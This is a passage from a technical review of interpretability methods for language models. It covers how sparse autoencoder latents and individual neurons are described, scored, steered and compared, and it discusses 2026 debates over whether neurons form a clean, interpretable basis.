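1. Run the network and the SAE on a large sample of text, in their case ten million tokens, and record where each latent is active.
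2. Show a language model some passages that activate a latent, with the active tokens marked. They used 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
3. Ask the language model for a short description of what the passages have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model along with other passages, and score how well it predicts where the latent is active.

They put the cost of describing a million latents at about $200.

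Researchers do this scoring in several ways. In simulation, the scoring model predicts how active the latent is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. This takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that take less and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scoring model reads a whole passage and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the scoring model predicts whether the latent is active on the marked tokens.

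Detection and fuzzing can give the same description different scores. Suppose a latent is active on the word "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its description is just "the word *bank*". The description scores well on fuzzing if the wrong marks fall on other words. It scores worse on detection because it also predicts activity on "bank" in texts about money.

The description also depends on which passages the language model is given in the second step. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the passages where the latent was most active, the descriptions were often concise and accurate for those passages but didn't cover the latent's weaker activity. When they sampled passages evenly across strong and weak activity, the descriptions were sometimes too broad to be useful.

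### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical neuron that responds to pets. Among six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, only the dogs and the cat activate it. A description's precision is the share of the pictures it fits that activate the neuron, and its recall is the share of the activating pictures that it fits.

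| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |

Suppose a neuron activates on pictures of pets, and one of the three pictures that activate it shows a cat. The description "cat" has perfect precision, since every cat activates the neuron, but it misses the other two pictures. "Animal" fits all three, so it has the same recall as the correct description, "pet", even though it also covers animals that don't activate the neuron. A common test shows people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asks whether a description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so a description that is too broad can still score well.

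One study tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a feature by damaging correct descriptions. One check deleted half of the correct labels at random, which makes a description too narrow, and the other added wrong labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the inputs that both activate the feature and fit the description, as a share of those that do either). AUROC failed, and so did correlation when computed on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs.

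A test can miss that a description is too broad when the latent is rarely active. Suppose that in every 1,000 texts, a latent is active on one, and its description fits that text and nine others. Only a tenth of the texts that fit the description activate the latent. But in a test with 50 active and 50 inactive texts, fewer than one inactive text would fit the description on average, so the description's accuracy would be about 99.5%.

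### Sign and basis

A description score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Negating the atom while keeping the encoder would leave the score unchanged, but the latent would then push activations in the opposite direction.

Negating the encoder row as well gives a latent that responds to different inputs and needs its own description. One of the two may be easier to describe, but this doesn't show which way the feature points. The "French" and "not French" latents from the discussion of baselines are an extreme case, because the same predictions describe both. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tokens are French, and that a description correctly identifies eight of them, misses two and wrongly includes two others. Correlation gives both latents the same score, since reversing both the predictions and the activity doesn't change it. F1 is 0.80 for "French" and 0.998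 for "not French", because almost all the tokens are not French and are correctly predicted as such. So F1, which passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks, gives the higher score to the latent that would be rejected for not being sparse.

A high score doesn't determine a basis either. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, "blue", "square" and "blue square" are all exact descriptions of possible latents, so a dictionary of colours and shapes and a dictionary of their combinations could both get perfect scores. Latents that mix unrelated features do tend to score lower, because short descriptions of them are hard to find. But "French text or DNA sequences" could describe such a latent exactly, so how much lower it scores depends partly on how long a description may be and how good the language model is at finding it.

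### Random networks and random dictionaries

If description scores measured what a network has learned, they should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on versions with random weights. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so repeated tokens had different vectors.

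They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. For the largest model, the AUROC curves of trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near the chance level of 0.5. The trained and random curves were further apart for the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

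A random network still processes each occurrence of a word similarly, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. In an untrained network, one latent was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens and found a difference between random and trained networks that the average score did not show. In random networks, the activity was usually concentrated on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents had accurate descriptions even though they were active on many different tokens.

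A random network arguably does compute something, since it preserves or even sharpens the sparse structure of its input, and the SAE describes this correctly. If so, an accurate description is not evidence of anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained networks, but conclude that the average score can't show it. Agreement between seeds may be a better test, because Gerasimov and colleagues found very few stable latents in an untrained GPT-2.

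Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They had a language model describe each latent from up to 15 passages, then tested the description on 50 passages where the latent was active and 50 where it was inactive. Average accuracy was 0.90 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for one whose atoms had to stay near random starting directions. The encoder was still free to learn and the score doesn't depend on the atoms, which makes the small gap less surprising. Fixing the encoder rows at random is a harder test, and about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

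At an L0 of 225, a single latent from the ordinary SAE predicted concepts such as sentiment or programming language with an accuracy of 0.70, where chance is 0.50. Accuracy was also 0.70 with random atoms, and 0.65 with random encoder rows. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

Their editing test separated learned atoms from strictly random ones much better than single-latent prediction did. The test copies selected latent weights from one city to another, and it succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. At an L0 of 160 or more, the ordinary SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, and the SAE with fixed random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62. The version with atoms kept near their random starts did at least as well as the ordinary one, reaching 0.78, but those atoms could still change considerably during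 training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that none of the standard tests can certify that an SAE has found meaningful features, and their results support this.

### Ablation, steering and substitution

Besides steering, researchers mainly use ablation and substitution to measure effects on the network. In ablation, they set a latent's weight to zero and measure how the output changes. In substitution, they replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the next-token loss increases. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

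Substitution replaces a network's activations with their reconstruction and measures how much the output changes. This improves on squared error because it ignores reconstruction errors that don't matter to the network. But like squared error, it can't distinguish a dictionary D from DA⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, because D with codes z and DA⁻¹ with codes Az give the same reconstruction. Ablation and steering test individual dictionary atoms by changing an atom's contribution to the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

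In 2024, Braun, Taylor and colleagues, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, made the network's output the target of training. Their end-to-end SAE doesn't try to reconstruct the activation. Its loss is the difference between the model's output probabilities with and without the substitution, plus the usual sparsity penalty. A second version adds the squared error at all later layers. They compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that raised its loss of 3.14 by similar amounts:

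| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.14 |
| Output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.14 |
| Output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.12 |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents, so the ordinary SAE must have used many of its latents on details that hardly affect the output, as in the earlier example from Shi and colleagues.

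However, end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds learned quite different atoms. This can happen if, for example, the later layers use only the sum of two coordinates. The activations (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then all produce the same output, so an SAE could use an atom along either axis or along the diagonal. With an end-to-end SAE inserted, the activations in later layers also differed from the original ones, so the network may have computed the same output in a different way.

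Including the later layers' activations in the loss largely solved both problems. The atoms became similar across seeds, and the later activations stayed about as close to the original ones as with an ordinary SAE. Automatic interpretation scores were no lower than for ordinary SAEs, but either end-to-end version took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Matching the output alone therefore doesn't determine the dictionary, but also matching the later activations narrows the choice considerably.

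### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

When researchers already understand a task, they can build a dictionary from labels and see how close an SAE comes to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on three properties of the sentence: the name to be predicted, the repeated name and which of them comes first. For each value of each property they computed a vector, for example

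u(Mary) = (mean activation when the answer is Mary) − (mean of all activations)

An activation is then roughly the overall mean plus three such vectors. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtract u(Mary) and add u(Anna). The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same token as it does with the real activation from a sentence about Anna.

An SAE's latents have no labels, so Makelov and colleagues removed one active latent and added one from the target sentence, choosing latents that brought the activation close to the target. An SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could score well on this test without separating the three properties, because a single swap could replace the whole activation. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction the removed latent had accounted for. This measurement distinguishes a dictionary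 of properties from a dictionary of combinations, which description scores can't do, but only for properties chosen in advance.

TopK and Gated SAEs trained on these sentences came close to the supervised dictionary, while ordinary ReLU SAEs did markedly worse. Substituting the ReLU SAEs' reconstructions for the model's activations had preserved its performance well, but that didn't guarantee that individual latents were useful for editing. An SAE with fixed random atoms did much worse than a trained one.

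The SAEs compared best with the supervised dictionary when the researchers chose latents for each edit by their effect on the activation. They compared less well when the researchers chose the latents whose activity best matched the labels, which suggests that explanation and effect can select different latents. The conditions also favoured the SAEs, since the sentences followed a few templates and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents, one for each property. ReLU SAEs trained on general text did even worse at editing than those trained on the task.

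### Interpretable latents and useful latents

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested the link between interpretability and steering on 90 SAEs, which covered five designs, six levels of sparsity and three language models. They gave each SAE an interpretability score, based on automatic interpretation, and a steering score. A language model gave the steered output three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

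The researchers then checked whether SAEs with higher interpretability also steered better. They used a rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of SAEs ranked in the same order by both scores minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.30, so the orders matched for about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated scores. It was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and close to zero or negative for those with more than 500 active latents.

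Next, they selected latents by effect. They amplified each latent, measured the change in the log probability of the model's most likely next token, and chose latents that caused large changes in either direction, regardless of what the latents mean. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.13 to 0.33. An earlier method, which checks whether amplifying a latent promotes the tokens associated with it, scored 0.23. After selection by effect, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

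Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which by itself raises the steering score. They also compared averages for whole SAEs, so their results don't show whether latents with better descriptions steer better than others in the same SAE.

A latent may also have a simple effect but no simple description of the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but a description of its inputs had a detection score of only 0.6. For such cases they propose describing the effect. The scoring model is given text that the network generated with and without the intervention, and the score is how much more likely that model rates the description after the text with the intervention than after the text without it. They compare interventions of equal strength, because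 a strong enough intervention can make any latent's effect easy to describe by forcing the same output every time.

The opposite case is a latent that matters to the model but can't steer it in a fixed direction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this by ablating the same latent in many texts:

effect = (output without the latent) − (output with the full reconstruction)

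The output here is the model's scores for every possible next token. The baseline is the reconstruction instead of the original activation, which keeps the SAE's error out of the measured effect. Ablating a latent always moves the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn this into different changes in the output. The researchers therefore checked whether a latent's effects pointed in one direction, lay along one axis with both signs, filled a few dimensions or were scattered.

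One study used three types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B and began with latents that help the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 such latents with enough data, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Another 14 had effects along one axis but with opposite signs in different texts, so steering with a fixed sign would be wrong for some texts. Depending on the type of SAE, 14% to 36% of the latents had effects with at least some low-dimensional structure, usually in more than one direction.

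Consistent effects were also rare among latents that support operations on the prompt itself, such as copying a word or applying a rule. Only 3 of 239 selected latents had an effect in one consistent direction (counting a latent once for each task that selected it). But the selected latents were important. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words, and the model has to give the right label for a pair. Ablating nine selected latents of a TopK SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine equally active random latents lowered it to 94% on average.

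A latent can have a clear function even if its effects are scattered. A latent that helps copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one text and "car" in another. The description "supports copying" could be right for both, even though no single direction in the output matches it. Hoang and colleagues also consider every token in the vocabulary. Someone steering a model may care about only one behaviour, which a latent could shift consistently while its other effects vary. For the recall task, they selected 12,900 of the about 65,000 latents in the ReLU SAE, so many of these probably had only a minor role.

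### Selecting for a purpose

The best criterion depends on what the latents are for, and each one needs a comparison that could show it has failed:

| Purpose | Select by | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Finding texts that have some property | F1 on a representative sample that includes inactive texts | A linear probe trained on labels |
| Explaining why the model gave an output | Change in that output after ablation | Equally active latents chosen at random |
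| Steering | Effect on the desired behaviour in new prompts, including its sign | The difference in means |
| Editing one property in a well-understood task | Success of small edits that leave other properties alone | A supervised dictionary |
| Showing that the network learned a feature | An accurate description that covers more than single words, and an effect on the output | The same procedure on a random network |

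Measuring the effect of every latent on every behaviour takes a lot of compute, so it helps to filter the latents first. For steering, a test of effect that takes little compute is a better first filter than description quality, because discarding poorly described latents could remove some of the best candidates, such as the latent for reputation. Descriptions can be added afterwards to help people understand the selected latents. Filtering by description does little harm when the goal is to find texts.

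## Neurons as the network's own basis

An SAE's atoms depend on its seed, its size and its training loss, but a network's neurons come with its weights. Two researchers who study the same network will always find the same neurons. What singles them out is the non-linear function, which acts on each neuron separately and therefore gives a different result after a rotation. Take the vector (1, −1) and turn it by 45°, either after or before applying ReLU:

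| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then turn | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Turn, then ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

Rotating a layer's neurons before the activation function gives a different result from rotating them after it, so the next matrix can't undo the rotation. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. With ReLU, the only changes of basis still possible are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number while dividing its output weights by the same number. Neither changes which inputs activate a neuron.

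The architecture fixes the neuron axes but doesn't determine what each neuron learns to represent. Training could still spread one feature over ten neurons or make one neuron respond to ten features. Whether neurons are good units is an empirical question that several groups revisited in 2026.

### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream has no such function. Let R be a rotation. Replace every stream vector x with Rx, every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, and every matrix V that writes to it with RV. Since Rᵀ undoes R, each layer receives the same input as before:

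(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

The same R has to apply at every layer, because each layer adds its output to what the earlier layers wrote.

Most transformers also normalize the stream before a layer reads it, which can break the symmetry. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation doesn't change. But it then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this singles out the axes. To allow rotations, we first have to fold the gains into the next matrix by multiplying each column by the corresponding gain. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), but if we first rotate (1, 1) by 45° to get (0, 1.41), the subtraction gives (−0.71, 0.71). This subtraction is linear, so we can fold it into the matrices that write to the stream.

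If the stream's axes are arbitrary, two networks trained from different seeds could hold the same features in differently rotated streams. A 2026 forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, tests this on nine Pythia-70M models that differ in their seeds. The first model's SAE had a negative explained variance on the other models' activations at every layer from the second block onwards. Once the activations were rotated to best align the two models on the same text, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations also looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries) was 31.99, and for a random rotation in 512 dimensions it should be about √(2 × 512) = 32.

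The experiment is a good reason not to apply one model's SAE directly to another, but it is weaker evidence that the models share features. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, and random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a high score after alignment may only mean that the covariances match. The paper also reports that atoms from different models had an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 without any alignment. That is hard to reconcile with the models differing by a random rotation, which would leave corresponding atoms almost perpendicular. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random atoms and stayed close to them. The experiment also used a separate rotation at each layer, although the exact symmetry allows only one for the whole stream. No model tested had more than about 71 million parameters.

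A neuron's input is the dot product of its weights with the stream, so rotating both together doesn't affect the neuron. Within one model, the layers also seem to share a set of axes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

### The sign of a gated neuron

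Many recent language models use gated neurons of a type called SwiGLU. Such a neuron has two sets of input weights, the gate weights g and the up-weights u, and one output vector w. Its activity is a single number:

a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x), where SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The neuron adds aw to the residual stream. SiLU(t) is close to t when t is large and positive, and close to zero when t is large and negative.

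Negating u and w together changes nothing, because (−a)(−w) = aw. A ReLU neuron has no such symmetry, and neither does the gate, because SiLU(−t) isn't −SiLU(t). As with signed SAE atoms, n gated neurons have 2ⁿ versions that behave identically. An example shows what the signs mean:

| Gate input | Up input | SiLU of the gate input | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
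| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

The negation reverses every sign in the last column, but the neuron still adds the same vectors to the stream. Whether a given activity counts as positive or negative is therefore an arbitrary result of training. Under either sign convention, an open gate lets the neuron push the stream either way along one line, and the up input determines which way. Researchers call the two signs of a neuron's activity its poles.

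Someone who looks only at positive activity can miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" when the prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron's gate is open only when its activity is negative, so the vector it adds is −w. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

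The two poles needn't have opposite meanings. When the gate is wide open, the activity is roughly the product of the gate input p and the up input q, and

pq = ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)²

The positive pole therefore responds most strongly along g + u and the negative pole along g − u, so a gated neuron acts as two detectors that write opposite vectors. The dot product of these directions is ‖g‖² − ‖u‖², which is zero if g and u have the same length. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that the directions are approximately perpendicular in trained models, and count each neuron as two features.

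Negative inputs to a neuron's non-linear function also matter, even though the function lets little of them through. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, setting only these inputs to zero in a small group of neurons made the models much worse at grammar, while the same change to many more neurons outside the group left grammar largely intact.

### Revisiting polysemantic neurons

Most researchers gave up on neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons in a one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this kind of evidence.

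Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which early interpretability researchers found some of the best-known polysemantic neurons. They could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In a small version, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in a large one, separate neurons responded to specific cars. If lack of space had forced unrelated things into the same neuron, the small versions should have been full of arbitrary mixtures.

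Cammarata also withdraws a well-known example. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to be a way of storing "car" as a pattern over unrelated neurons, so that later layers could recover it. According to the essay, nothing in the network recovers "car" from that pattern, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like it. This removes an important piece of evidence for superposition in vision models, but it has little bearing on language models, which have to represent many more rare facts.

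For those, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with small related ones, while about 7% have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's function branches out during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

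Watching a neuron develop is better evidence than looking for a link between its jobs afterwards, because a person or a language model can find some link between almost any two things. The 90% figure needs a control for this, such as asking the same judges about jobs taken from two different neurons. When Wieciech and colleagues ran that kind of control on SAE latents, the two sides of a latent were unrelated about as often as random pairs.

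The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the *Titanic* and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata points out that some "unrelated jobs" are errors by the labeling tool. The tool used only the preceding text, so it missed cases in which the *Titanic* neuron was active because the next word was "boat".

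### Pruning, modes and descriptions

The companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The paper tests how many neurons matter, how many different functions each one has, and whether a description of a neuron can predict what it does.

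For the first test, they ranked the neurons in the selected experts by how strongly they were active on each token and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, it would have risen by 0.058, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average. Most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the network came when its activity was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

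The second test examines what a neuron does rather than what activates it. For a sample of a neuron's activity, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They then clustered these small circuits into what they call modes. Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron's circuit includes the same earlier and later neurons in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes.

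A small number of modes would mean little if any direction gave the same result, so Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as baselines. If neurons are the natural way to divide the layer, a random mixture of neurons should have more modes than a single neuron, because it responds to whatever activates any of its members. The fairest comparison is with random directions that are active as rarely as neurons, because sparsity alone could lower the number of modes.

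Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers checked in several ways:

- **Detection.** A language model with the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's strong activity token by token, and the researchers used the predictions in place of the real values. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
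- **Synthesis.** A language model wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests to pass because, as with SAE latents, random text rarely exposes a description that is too broad. If a neuron that responds to Colorado were described as "US states", passages about Utah would be a harder test. Simulation is more convincing because the description has to predict when the neuron activates and how strongly, and because the score measures what matters in the model's computation. But simulation covers only strong activity, which is also the easiest to describe.

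### How many neurons a model needs

The pruning result comes from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, the study measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

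| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person can't read 286,000 neurons to explain one token, so sparsity adds only limited support to the argument, even if each neuron is easy to describe, as Goodfire claims. Those neurons include everything the model needs for a good prediction, so explaining one particular behaviour might take far fewer.

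inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's test had left out part of the model. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues kept all of its neurons. Counting them raises the share of active neurons that the pruned model kept from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together instead, the model needs 12% to stay within the same loss.

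The router may also explain some of the apparent selectivity of an expert's neurons, because the tokens it sends to that expert already resemble each other. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens by k-means clustering instead of by the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not hold for the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, but plans a labelling study to do so.

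### Neurons with several modes

Whether a neuron with several modes is one feature depends on the definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce strong activity and changing that activity affects behaviour related to each concept. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for "Tornado". This neuron is polysemantic under the survey's definition if both modes affect the output, however rare the second mode is. Goodfire still considers it a good unit of analysis because a short description can cover both modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

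The number of features a neuron has can also depend on whether we count by its inputs or its output. The "John" neuron has two features if we count by what activates it, since a password cracker and a Gospel have little in common, but only one if we count by what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap count by output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out neurons that contribute one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

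Another option is to make the mode the unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, one for each concept, and uses language models to describe each group separately. This makes the descriptions more precise, but the researcher again has to choose how finely to divide the texts. The network also has no separate component for each group to intervene on. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so deleting it to remove Colorado also removes "Tornado", unless the researcher deletes it only in certain texts.

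Cammarata doesn't think the count matters much. He considers it partly a matter of taste whether closely related idioms in two languages are one feature or two, and thinks it's more important to know why they share a neuron. That is reasonable if the goal is only to understand a model, but the count does matter for listing the model's features or removing one of them.

### The choice of text

The modes and descriptions found for a neuron can only reflect the texts in the sample. If one in 10,000 of a neuron's strong activations belongs to a second mode, a sample of 1,000 strong activations will miss that mode about 90% of the time. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

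testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes this the main objection to Goodfire's results. People want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on ordinary text isn't enough. The post proposes tests on nonsense, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, on system prompts, on strings that are known to make models behave strangely, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. For example, one could invent a random environment, list some observations from it and ask for the next. A useful explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than someone who has just read the prompt.

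The objection identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that neurons behave differently on such texts. Some texts were written to activate a neuron more strongly than 10 billion tokens of ordinary data. These go beyond the sample, but they test only what the description already covers. Goodfire has not replied in the comments on this post or on inneratom-ai's.

### Neurons and learned dictionaries

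Other groups have compared neurons with learned dictionaries. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used neurons to trace circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

They kept only the most active neurons and corrected the layer's output with one trained linear map. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the reconstruction error was much higher. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

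Many transcoder latents also turned out to be copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 to those of one neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, such latents accounted for around half of all latent activity in late layers, but for almost none in early ones. They were also far more likely than other latents to reappear when the researchers trained a transcoder from another seed:

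| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that reappear | Neuron features | Neuron features that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest transcoder, 94% of neuron features reappeared, compared with about 9% of the other latents. This is strong evidence that neurons are the part of the layer that separate runs can consistently recover. In the largest transcoder, however, about half of the recurring latents were not neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that only neuron features recur is too strong there.

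The comparison favours neurons only on some measures. Their strongest activity was about as easy to interpret as a transcoder latent's, but they were clearly harder to interpret across their whole range of activity. They also missed specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 76% of the phrases with transcoders, but for almost none with neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, it did for 20% with neurons.

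The theoretical dispute is about where superposition occurs. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because having superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On either view, a network's weights are still hard to interpret. Neurons are connected through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so one neuron's output vector can overlap with another's input weights even if the two are never active together. A large weight between two well-understood neurons may therefore have no function.

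Neurons are practical to use because they need no training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

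## Whether selection can recover natural features

Goodfire's case for neurons rests on the idea that a network's natural units are the ones it computes with. Other researchers call a feature natural for different reasons:

| A feature is natural | when | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| for the network | the network uses it as a unit | changing it has a predictable effect on later layers |
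| in the world | it is a property of the world that many learners converge on | networks with different designs and training data all represent it |
| to people | it matches a category that people find meaningful | a short description predicts when it is present |

A feature can be natural in one of these senses but not in another. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest SAE, one latent responded to "the" in mathematical prose. People recognize this category, but the network might represent "the" and mathematical prose only separately. Suppose that "the" raises the score of some next word by 1 and mathematical prose raises it by 2. If the two together raise it by 3, the combination has no effect beyond those of its parts, so it isn't a unit for the network. If they raise it by 5, something in the network responds to the combination. Even then, a later layer could be computing the combination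 from two separate features, so the layer under study may not represent it as a single feature.

Image classifiers can rely on faint patterns that people can't see but that predict the label of an ordinary photograph, so a feature can be natural for the network without being natural to people.

### Till's "true features"

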